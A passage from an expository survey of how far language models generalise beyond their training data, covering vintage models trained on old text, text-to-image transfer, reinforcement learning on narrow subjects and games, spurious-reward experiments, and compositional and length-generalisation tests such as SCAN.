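Whether a network can make up for an omission depends largely on whether the missing thing is a fact or a skill. A network trained only on text written by 1930 can't work out who was president of the United States in 1936, because nothing in that text determines the answer. The same text contains no computer programs, but it does contain arithmetic, ciphers and step-by-step instructions, so the network might need only a few examples to learn the skill of programming.

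### Text first, pictures later

Language models trained only on text can write programs that draw recognisable scenes. Han, Tong and colleagues note in *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) that earlier researchers used such drawings to train image-recognition networks that then worked on real photographs. Han and colleagues wanted to know which kinds of text give language models this ability.

They pretrained language models, most with three billion weights, on different mixtures of text, and then connected each one to a ready-made image encoder, a network that turns a picture into numbers. A small connecting network was trained on a million captioned pictures to translate the encoder's output into a form the language model could process. They then fine-tuned the combined system on 3.5 million instructions, about two million of which came with pictures. The language models were pretrained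 without images, but the encoder had been trained on many. The experiment therefore measures how well a text-trained network learns to use pictures, and doesn't test whether it can see without them.

Scores on questions about pictures rose as the share of code, mathematics and scientific reasoning in the text increased to about 75%. Descriptions of how things look also helped, but a small amount was enough. On questions that require reasoning about a picture, the trend was nearly the same with three different encoders. Han and colleagues conclude that reasoning learned from text carries over to images, while perception depends more on the encoder and on training on pictures. When they removed the fine-tuning examples that exercise perception, scores fell most on reading text and charts in images and on general questions. Reading text and charts was a weak point anyway, and one of the models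 scored about 18% on it.

The gains are smaller than they may sound. When the researchers asked the models to explain their answers, another language model judged only 4.5% of the explanations sound for models trained on text without code reasoning, and only 9.5% for models trained on code reasoning alone. Han and colleagues also point out that models can "hack" visual tasks using language alone, so some correct answers may not depend on the picture.

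They then trained two larger models, each with seven billion weights, on a trillion tokens apiece. Reasoning made up about 33% of one model's training text and 52% of the other's.

| Type of question about pictures | Less reasoning text | More reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| General | 46.9 | 49.6 |
| Science and mathematics | 28.4 | 29.0 |
| Reading text and charts | 21.5 | 23.6 |
| Counting, depth and visual puzzles | 46.3 | 46.6 |

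The model trained on more reasoning text did better on every type. But it gained most on general questions and reading, which Han and colleagues classify as mainly perception, and hardly at all on the two types they classify as mainly reasoning. This is roughly the opposite of what one would expect from the smaller experiments. The model trained on more reasoning text also predicted ordinary text better, so it may simply have been better overall.

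### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that networks trained on different data, and even different media, converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. This would explain why text should help with images, since text and photographs both record the same world. If bowls and spoons occur together 50 times as often as chance would predict, a large enough collection of text or photographs should reflect that.

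*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) sets out the idea more exactly. A network represents each event as a list of numbers, and the inner product of the lists for two events *a* and *b* should reproduce

log( *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)) ),

which is positive for events that occur together more often than chance would predict and negative for events that avoid each other.

The usual test uses a collection of photographs with captions. For each photograph, researchers use an image model to find, say, the 20 most similar photographs, and a language model to find the 20 captions most similar to that photograph's caption. They then count how many photograph-caption pairs appear on both lists. In a collection of 1,000 pairs, two unrelated models would agree on about 2% of each list. Researchers compare the lists because comparing the two models' numbers directly would be meaningless.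 Han and colleagues found that training the language model on more reasoning text generally raised this score, but training it only on reasoning text lowered the score again, perhaps because such text lacks words for many things in pictures.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that much of the evidence for the hypothesis weakened once the similarity measurements were corrected. Similarity scores rise when networks get wider or deeper, even if their representations have no more in common. A deeper network has more layers to compare, for instance, so the best match is more likely to score high by chance. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the data so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, measured how high the scores still got, and judged the real scores against that baseline. After this correction, the apparent convergence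 in the overall arrangement of the data largely disappeared. The networks still tended to place the same items close together, but not at the same distances. For example, two models might both place scarlet next to crimson, but closer together in one than in the other.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that the reported link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models holds only when similarity is measured by comparing neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that measures of neighbours and measures of overall arrangement differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so differences between their results are hard to interpret.

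Philosophers object to the word "reality". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that representations from different media resemble one another, but argues that a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs when a horse is present, but also when a cow is present on a dark night, correlations can't settle whether the state represents horses or horses-or-cows-at-night. Two networks could therefore agree because they share a spurious correlation.

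The modest version of the hypothesis is the useful one for narrow data. Suppose you know only that scarlet is close to crimson and that teal is far from both. Shown three unlabelled paint samples, one of each colour, you could pick out the teal one, but you would need some labelled samples to tell scarlet from crimson. If text teaches a network roughly which things are similar, this would explain why a million captioned pictures can connect a language model to an image encoder, but it gives no reason to think that the network could do without the captions.

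### Models with a historical cut-off

A modern language model asked to make a famous discovery may recall it, because its training data describe it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a model with 20 billion weights could tell which of two theories reinterpreted existing results, as Einstein's relativity did with Lorentz's equations. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials when the theories had their usual names and in 48% when the researchers replaced the names with arbitrary ones. Guessing would give 50%. Relativity was the exception, at 100% in both cases, because its formula is recognisable whatever its symbols are called. The test was small, with only five episodes, two of them invented, but it suggests that disguising the question isn't enough to rule out recall.

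The alternative is to train a model only on text from before a certain date. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, calls these vintage language models. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, which has about seven billion weights, on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. The Ranke-4B models have cut-offs from 1913 to 1946, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which itself describes models trained on Polish from before 1918. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) does something similar for classical Chinese.

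Keeping later text out is hard because publishers add modern introductions and footnotes to old books, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. Levine and colleagues filtered their documents for anachronisms, but talkie can still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and it produces some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM to periodicals, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the other about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The catalogue gave the year each series began, so later volumes of any series that started before 1913 could pass the filter.

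To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked several vintage models about 1,744 historical events. A strict score required the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. The version of talkie trained for conversation passed on 34.5% of events before its cut-off and none after it. TypewriterLM's best figures were 6.2% before and 0.1% after, which is about one event. These results suggest that most of the training text has the right dates, but they don't prove that a model is free of leakage. Talkie scored zero on later events even though Levine and colleagues had already found that it had information about Roosevelt's presidency. A small model called TimeCapsuleLLM also scored zero on later events, but it scored zero on earlier ones too.

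### Old text and general ability

Levine and colleagues trained a second model with the same design and amount of computation as talkie, but on modern web text. The modern model did better on average. Removing questions that no one could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and handling numbers. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the many errors software makes when transcribing old pages from scans, rather than from the lack of later text. In a separate experiment, models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human-typed versions of the same texts.

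Wording also matters. In the HellaSwag test, a model chooses the most plausible of four continuations of an everyday scene. Luo and colleagues kept only timeless scenes, such as cooking and fishing, and had a modern language model rewrite some of them in 1800s prose.

| Model | Modern wording | Old wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (text to 1900) | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| TypewriterLM (text to 1913) | 36.2 | 40.0 |
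| Talkie (text to 1930) | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL (web text) | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B (web text) | 66.2 | 54.0 |

The oldest models gained from the old wording and the modern ones lost a lot, so tests in modern English underrate vintage models. But Qwen3-4B still has the highest score in the right-hand column, though it has less than a third as many weights as talkie. TypewriterLM scored 27.9% on a set of harder school science questions. Luo and colleagues regard this as a sign of non-trivial reasoning because it is close to GPT-2 XL's 28.2%. However, random guessing would score about 25%.

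A network trained on broad data can apparently become better at a narrow part of it than a network trained on little else, even at writing in the style of a past period, where a vintage model should have an advantage. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that prompting alone did not make modern models write convincingly as if they lived in the past. But when *Chronologic* (2026) tested how well models match the style of a given decade, OpenAI's GPT-5 series did better than talkie, which did better than several other modern models. Training on a century of text doesn't by itself teach a network to tell the decades apart, and talkie's text probably comes mostly from the later ones.

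### Learning Python from 1930

Programming is a cleaner test of a missing skill than history questions are of missing facts, because stray paragraphs about the New Deal in the training data can supply facts but can't teach a model to code. Levine and colleagues put a few Python functions into the input of their vintage models and asked for a new one, allowing 100 attempts per problem. The number of problems solved rose slowly but steadily with model size. The vintage models were still far behind models trained on the web, and every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples.

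In the best example, the input contained a cipher function that shifts each letter of a message five places along the alphabet. Talkie wrote the function that undoes this by copying the first one and changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model with 100 attempts at copying a line can also get the sign right by luck, and people were writing about ciphers long before 1930.

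After much more training on code, leaving a century out of talkie's data made surprisingly little difference. ricdomolm's *talkie-1930-coder*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports fine-tuning talkie on 100,000 records of software agents working on code. The resulting model fixed an average of 4.5% of 446 real faults in Python projects, or between 16 and 23 faults per run. After the same fine-tuning, the twin trained on web text fixed 5.8%, or between 23 and 31 per run, according to ricdomolm's *talkie-web-coder*.

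So the twin is probably better, but not by much, considering that web text includes code. However, both results are very low, and two models are more likely to look alike when neither can do much. The comparison also lacks a network fine-tuned from random weights, so nobody can say how much of the skill came from the old books and how much from the 100,000 records. The old text must have taught the model to read the English in the fault reports, but it may not have contributed much else.

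### Rediscovering physics

Hassabis has suggested a more ambitious test of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. General relativity is a reasonable choice because most of what Einstein needed was already in print. Special relativity dated from 1905, and astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. Penicillin would be a bad choice, because a model can't learn from text that a particular mould kills bacteria until someone has noticed it.

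Levine and colleagues propose tests of this kind for talkie but report no results. Michael Hla has tried something similar with GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion weights. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla used reinforcement learning to train it to explain observations that nineteenth-century physics could not, such as radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's own physics test, and a later version scored higher.

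It is hard to call that a rediscovery. The page lists 22 billion training tokens for the base model, and *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* states that the standard base of that size included some text from after 1900, which is why Hla trained a cleaner line of models. Even a perfectly clean base would leave some hints, because someone who knows modern physics chose the observations, and picking the few results that matter out of thousands was a large part of the original achievement. If the scoring also rewards answers for resembling the modern explanation, each round of training adds a little more of that explanation to the weights.

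*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) argues that testing whether AI systems can rediscover known theories from older evidence is informative even if they never produce a new theory of physics. If a system could rediscover relativity this way but found nothing new today, that would suggest that the remaining theories are too complicated or too hard to test. The argument first requires a model to rediscover relativity without having seen it in its training data.

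There is also some dispute about whether a discovery counts as a fact or a skill. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) argues that discoveries often begin as plausible guesses, and are neither arbitrary facts nor conclusions that follow systematically from known ones. It uses the Good-Turing statistic to estimate how much a model's data leave undiscovered. If 50 of 1,000 facts drawn from a source have appeared only once, the chance that the next one will be new is about 5%. The claim about guesses seems right, but the statistic is less helpful for a deliberate omission, because it concerns further draws from the same source. Drawing more text from 1911, for example, would never have turned up general relativity.

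### One subject left out, or only one left in

Training a model on everything except one subject gives the clearest separation of facts from skills. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. The models lacked the filtered knowledge, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The gap was fairly hard to fill, even by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens about the subject. But the models could use the missing information when it was supplied in the input, for example by a search tool.

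One would expect this if filtering removes facts but leaves skills intact. A network also learns to read a passage and apply the information in it from every other subject in the data, so removing one subject hardly affects that ability. This is a drawback for safety, because filtering can't protect a model that can look things up.

It also means the data were never narrow in the way that matters for generality. In the experiments with linear tasks, networks became general when their training covered about 94% of the sphere, and a web collection without one branch of biology is surely closer to complete than that. Leaving out all images removes much more, but the remaining text still describes some of what can be seen. Han and colleagues used a language model to label passages by content, and it labeled 27% of the web passages and a third of the literary ones as containing descriptions of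 visible things.

Training on only one subject is a much harsher restriction. Han and colleagues also trained 16 models on 30 billion tokens each from a single source, such as law, medicine, food or computer code. Fewer than 4% of the code passages described anything visible. Yet after all 16 models received the same training with pictures, those that had started on reasoning-heavy sources such as code and mathematics were among the best at counting, depth and visual puzzles, as were those that had started on the arts and on food. The later training included 1.5 million text-only instructions, so the code models didn't have to learn all their English from comments in programs.

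No model first trained on text about a single subject recognised what was in a picture as well as the model first trained on varied web text. Han and colleagues tested this with 1,861 pictures and questions about which of four things each one contained. The web-text model led most clearly when the object filled less than 60% of the picture, and its lead shrank considerably when the object filled most of it. The researchers suggest that varied text names many small things that more specialised writing never mentions.

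## Whether reinforcement learning on one subject or game improves others

Han and colleagues trained their single-subject models on text about one field before exposing them to others. Reinforcement learning usually goes from broad to narrow. A language model is trained on text about nearly everything, then by reinforcement learning on one subject, such as mathematics, or even one game. Several teams have tested whether this narrow training improves the model at anything else, and their results conflict.

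### Practice with checkable answers

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to one maths problem, with enough randomness that they differ. A program finds the final number in each answer and gives a reward of 1 if the number is correct and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests instead. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, then compares each reward with the average for the group. If four of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the reward for a right answer is 0.75 above average and the reward for a wrong one is 0.25 below. The algorithm makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

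If all 16 of the model's answers to a problem are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance of producing at least one right answer in 16 attempts. The method therefore needs a starting model that already succeeds sometimes.

Each reward also provides at most one bit of information, so 16 answers to each of 3,000 problems provide at most 48,000 bits, or 6 kilobytes. That is far too little to teach chemistry to a model that doesn't know any. It could be enough to choose between habits a model already has, such as checking a result or guessing.

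Some of the improvement in any such experiment may come from learning a trivial habit, writing answers in the form that the test expects. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that a grading program may reject a correct answer because of its format.

### Mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base model on the same maths problems. They trained one to imitate a larger model's correct solutions and the other by reinforcement learning, with feedback only on whether its own answers were right.

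| Test | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

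Imitation greatly improved the model's maths but made it much worse at following instructions, while reinforcement learning improved every score in the table. But a model of this size that answers only 10% of questions about a short conversation probably has trouble with the format. Both methods also raised the planning score from about 11 to more than 65, which looks more like learning how to take the test than learning to plan. The programming result is harder to explain this way, because imitation lowered that score.

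Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 existing models that do well at maths. Most had not improved much in other areas, but those trained by reinforcement learning did better outside maths than those trained by imitation. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of answers the model already produces, whereas imitation trains it to reproduce another model's text. In the controlled experiment, reinforcement learning changed the model's output probabilities less than imitation did, and the words it affected most were connectives such as "but" and "so".

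There is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning preserves old skills than that it produces new ones, although preserving skills is a weaker result. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with imitation on six general tests that did not cover mathematics. Imitation lowered the model's scores by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them essentially unchanged.

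### Subjects that gain and subjects that don't

In a study of six subjects, reinforcement learning on one subject raised scores in some of the others but did little for the rest. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, on 3,000 problems from one subject at a time. Scores in maths, code and science rose even when the model had trained on a different subject. Scores on logic puzzles, on predicting a program's output without running it, and on questions about tables rose little unless the model had trained on that same subject.

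Cheng and colleagues suspect that the first three subjects gained easily because Qwen had read so much about them in pretraining, though they didn't measure this directly. Practice in other subjects also improved scores on easy maths and programming tests much more than on competition-level ones. Compared with training on all the maths problems, training only on the harder ones raised the AIME 2024 score from 15.8 to 21.7 but lowered the score on HumanEval, a set of simple programming problems, from 82.3 to 73.1.

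The largest difference was on zebra puzzles, which give clues such as "the doctor lives next to the red house" and ask who lives where. A 7-billion-weight model trained on all six subjects, including these puzzles, scored 39.4. Three models of the same size that other teams had trained on maths or science scored 1.0 or less. The test gives partial credit, so even a randomly filled grid would usually earn something. Scores that low suggest that these three models often failed to produce a usable grid, so the gap probably overstates the difference in logical ability.

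In other experiments, the subject of practice hardly mattered for ordinary maths questions. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a model that started at 71.6% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, reached 79.8% after practising maths and 79.2% after practising chat, with rewards that involved no reference answers. The maths-trained model kept an advantage only on AIME. In an error analysis, the models made fewer reasoning mistakes after training. Formatting errors had been rare from the start, so better formatting can't explain the gains. However, models with nearly identical maths and code scores differed widely in the quality of their open-ended answers.

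If training on chat improves algebra about as much as training on algebra does, the transfer is surprisingly broad, but the subject practiced seems to matter little. The training probably strengthens some general way of working. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a model trained on 1,700 coding tasks. It attributes the gains on other coding tests to "a way of finishing work", since the model already had most of the knowledge.

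Transfer can also work in only one direction. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to pick the best of several answers. Training on maths helped them pick better code, but training on code did little to help them pick better maths answers, perhaps because software tests are a less reliable check than a known numerical answer.

### Noughts and crosses, poker and Snake

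Games are an even narrower source of practice, and a program can score them without human-written problems. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker against copies of themselves. In Kuhn poker, each of two players gets one card from a three-card deck and can bet a single chip. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move and received a reward only at the end of a game.

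The researchers then tested the models on eight sets of questions, mostly mathematical, and compared them with models trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Starting model | Before | Imitating games | Playing against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
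| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest Qwen model's score to 43.4, nearly as high as training on all three games together. The strategy for Kuhn poker can be written in a few lines and contains no algebra or geometry, so the improvement can't have come from knowledge of the game.

Liu and colleagues think that the games taught Qwen habits of reasoning. A player with the lowest card who faces a bet can compare folding, which loses one chip, with calling, which loses two. Someone solving an equation for an unknown whole number *n* can also work through cases, trying *n* = 0, then 1, then 2. Another language model classified the answers and found this kind of case analysis in 72% of late games and 71% of maths solutions. It found calculations of expected value in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These frequencies are consistent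 with the explanation but don't prove it, because case analysis is common in mathematical text and Qwen had already been trained on plenty of it.

The three base models, which had only been pretrained, gained between 8 and 10.5 points, while the two models that developers had already fine-tuned to answer questions gained 2.0 and 1.4. Some of the improvement from training on games may therefore come from skills that ordinary fine-tuning also teaches, such as finishing an answer properly.

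*Stratagem* (2026), a follow-up, argues that rewarding only the final result can also teach tricks that are useless elsewhere, such as the rule that a king beats a queen. Its method adds a reward for reasoning that looks transferable. This may work better, but the reward then depends on a judgement about what transfers, so the games are no longer the only source of guidance.

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two games with pictures, Snake on a 10 × 10 board and a puzzle about whether an object had turned by 90° or 180°. The model then improved more on three sets of illustrated maths questions than a model trained by reinforcement learning on maths. Snake helped most with questions about coordinates, and the rotation puzzle helped most with angles and lengths. This pattern is good evidence that the content of the games made some difference.

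But the training still included some mathematics. The prompts for Snake included advice, written by GPT-4o, to find the nearest apple by calculating Manhattan distances (the number of horizontal steps plus the number of vertical ones). Xie and colleagues report that such advice was important for the transfer. They also tested the model on seven Atari games it hadn't practised, and its total score rose from 1,253 to 2,251. Ms. Pacman accounts for 700 of the 998 extra points, while the score in Breakout fell from 9 to 0.

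More recent experiments use larger collections of games. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 game tasks drawn as grids of text symbols. The trained model then answered 63.48% of questions in Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated problems, which was more than versions trained on maths or code. That comparison covers one small model and one collection of problems, so it doesn't show that games are generally better training than maths or code.

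*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) tested transfer to much harder mathematics. A model with 7 billion weights first imitated solutions to logic puzzles and then practised them by reinforcement learning, with no maths problems in either phase. The share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts, on a set of very hard olympiad problems, rose from 16% to 36%.

### Rewards from a coin toss

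All these results have another possible explanation. If the starting model could already do the maths but often didn't, almost any training might draw the ability out. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with the right answer. Before the training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
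|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, even though they contain no information about mathematics. With Llama and OLMo models, however, random rewards brought little improvement or lowered scores.

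Much of the difference comes from a habit that Qwen2.5-Math acquired in pretraining. In 65% of its answers, it wrote a Python program and then predicted the program's output without being able to run it. It got 60.9% of those answers right, against 28.0% of the others. After training on random rewards, it wrote code in more than 90% of its answers. If it had written code every time with the same accuracy, its score would have risen to about 61%, so this habit could account for roughly half of the gain. Shao and colleagues mention that its writing also became less repetitive.

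The researchers use a detail of the GRPO algorithm to explain how random rewards can strengthen a habit. To keep training stable, GRPO stops pushing a token's probability up once it exceeds about 1.2 times its old value, and stops pushing it down once it falls below about 0.8 times that value. Without these limits, the pushes from random rewards would cancel out on average. But a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach 1.08, so only the lower limit affects it. Once its probability falls below 0.72, the downward pushes stop and the upward ones continue, so common choices tend to become more common. When the researchers removed the limits, the scores rose or fell by chance from one run to the next.

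Changing only the prompt gives more direct evidence that the ability was already there, because it leaves the weights unchanged. When Shao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points. The same opening cut the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a note by the same team, reports that a prompt unrelated to the questions raised the Qwen model's score by 19.4 points.

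### Replies to the objection

Despite the coin-toss result, correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

That suggests the model improved on MATH-500 because it had already seen the problems, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each one, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On new problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. If the model had seen the MATH-500 problems, part of the apparent transfer to old maths tests may be better recall.

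*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the explanation based on limits in GRPO. Its researchers trained on problems they believe Qwen2.5-Math had never seen, though the model may still have seen the test problems. The review reports that the limits had too little effect in these experiments to guide learning, and that some models outside the Qwen family also improved. The review treats the question as open.

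Liu and colleagues argue that uninformative rewards can't explain the benefit of self-play in games, since their model's performance collapsed when it played against an opponent that moved at random. This is only a partial answer, because the result of a game against a random opponent still depends on how well the model plays. Deciding the winner by a coin toss would be a closer parallel to uninformative rewards. The Llama result is better evidence for their argument, but an average gain of 2 points is small.

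### Changing the starting model

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) reports an experiment that varied only the starting model, using versions of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, from different stages of its training. Two versions learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, but their outcomes differed, so a lucky choice of which answers to reward can't explain the difference.

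The text used late in a model's training seems especially important. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the OctoThinker experiments, in which one reinforcement-learning recipe worked well on Qwen and failed on Llama. The researchers traced the difference to how much mathematics and step-by-step reasoning the models had been trained on just before reinforcement learning. The Octothinker model in the table of game results is a Llama model with additional training of this kind. It gained 8 points from the games, while the ordinary Llama model gained 2. The two models also differ in that the ordinary one had been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the additional training may not explain the whole gap.

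*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* applied reinforcement learning to one model at many points in its pretraining. Versions that did better before this training generally did better after it. But the training raised both the share of school maths problems the model solved in one attempt and the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts.

Some researchers compare models over many attempts because a model can improve a lot in single attempts without solving anything new. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, it has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Training that raises the 5% to 60% makes the model far more useful, but the model could already find the solution. Cheng and colleagues found that on AIME 2024, their smaller starting model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, but the larger one never did. On zebra puzzles, both trained models solved more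 even with many attempts, which suggests that they had learned something new, although their training had included zebra puzzles. The comparison also depends on how much randomness the researchers allow in the answers.

Training from scratch on artificial data avoids some of this uncertainty, because researchers know everything in the model's training data. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) built reasoning problems from a set of basic operations and controlled which kinds appeared in each training phase. To apply its reasoning in a rare kind of setting, a model needed some exposure to that setting in pretraining, but a little was enough. With the same amount of computation, adding an intermediate phase before reinforcement learning improved results on the hardest unfamiliar problems by 10.8% compared with reinforcement learning alone.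 *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) pretrained models on data from a known grammar, so every step of a solution could be checked. It describes later training as selecting and consolidating strategies that depend on the pretraining data.

### What narrow practice adds to broad reading

A Qwen model trained on Kuhn poker had already been trained on textbooks, programs and probably many solutions to olympiad problems. Its higher maths score after the poker training is evidence that the last phase of training can improve performance on a subject without covering it, but it can't show that poker, or any other narrow source, would produce mathematical ability in a network trained on nothing else.

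The same training would fail from the start on a network that chose tokens at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the network would produce a particular three-token move about once in 10^15 attempts, so it would almost never win a legal game. Researchers can avoid this by offering the network only legal moves. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go that way in 2017, starting from random weights and playing only against itself. It became stronger than any human player but could only play Go.

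Researchers could test how much the games themselves contribute by giving the same game training to two models whose pretraining differed only in whether it included mathematics. If both improved at maths, they would have learned something from the games that they hadn't learned from the text. The artificial experiments suggest that the model pretrained without mathematics would need at least a few examples of it first. Until someone runs that comparison, higher maths scores in a game-trained Qwen model are better evidence of what was in its pretraining data than of what a network can learn from games.

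## How the limits of generalisation are tested

Researchers can't tell how far a model has gone beyond its training data unless they know what the data contained. The surest way to know is to train a network from random weights and withhold certain cases, such as particular combinations of words or every input above a certain length, so that a correct answer to one of those cases can't have been memorised in training.

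### A new verb

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a test built from about 21,000 simple commands and the actions that carry them out. They trained recurrent networks to turn commands into actions, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. When they withheld a random fifth of the commands from training, the best networks got more than 99% of the withheld commands right.

Lake and Baroni trained networks on "jump" only as a command on its own, together with the full range of commands for walking, running and looking. A child who understands "walk twice" and learns the word "jump" can jump twice straight away, but the best network got only about 1% of the new jumping commands right. When they restricted "turn left" in the same way, the best network scored about 90%. The turning action still occurred in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had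 been trained on it in varied contexts. Another test used longer answers than those in training. The training answers had up to 22 actions and the test answers had at least 24, and the best score was about 21%.

Five years later, Lake and Baroni got a transformer to pass the jumping test. They trained it on many versions of the task in which the words' meanings were swapped, so it had to work out what each word meant from examples. This fits the later evidence that varied tasks push a network towards a general method. But the transformer failed when the answers were longer than those in training.

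### From 40 symbols to 500

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues tested whether networks generalise to strings longer than those they were trained on. They trained more than 20,000 networks on 15 tasks, using strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. The tasks came from different levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks formal languages by the machine needed to recognise them, from regular languages, which a finite automaton can recognise, to languages that need a stack or a tape.

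A task's level in the Chomsky hierarchy predicted fairly well which networks would succeed. Recurrent networks generalised on regular tasks but generally needed an attached stack or tape for harder ones. Some networks fitted the training strings perfectly but still failed on longer ones, however much training data they had.

Transformers did worse than the ranking would suggest. On parity over the whole string, one of the regular tasks, they got about 52% right on long strings, where guessing would give 50%. The training strings were long enough to determine the rule, since by the theorem on automata and grammars an ideal learner needs only strings of up to two symbols. The transformers still failed to learn this simple rule, probably partly because a transformer marks each token with its position, and the marks for positions above 40 never occurred in training.

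### Two operations on a string of letters

In theory, a transformer can solve parity and much else by writing out intermediate steps. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested how far this ability extends when the training data are narrow. They trained language models from scratch on two operations applied to strings of letters. The alphabet shift (A) moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The rotation (R) moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each task applies two operations in a row, and the model must write the intermediate string before the answer.

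On tasks from training, the models got everything right. The researchers then tested them on pairs of operations that they had withheld:

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Intermediate string correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA, AR, RA | RR | 100% | 0.01% |
| AR, RA, RR | AA | 100% | 0.01% |
| AR | RA | 0% | 100% |
| RA | AR | 0% | 100% |

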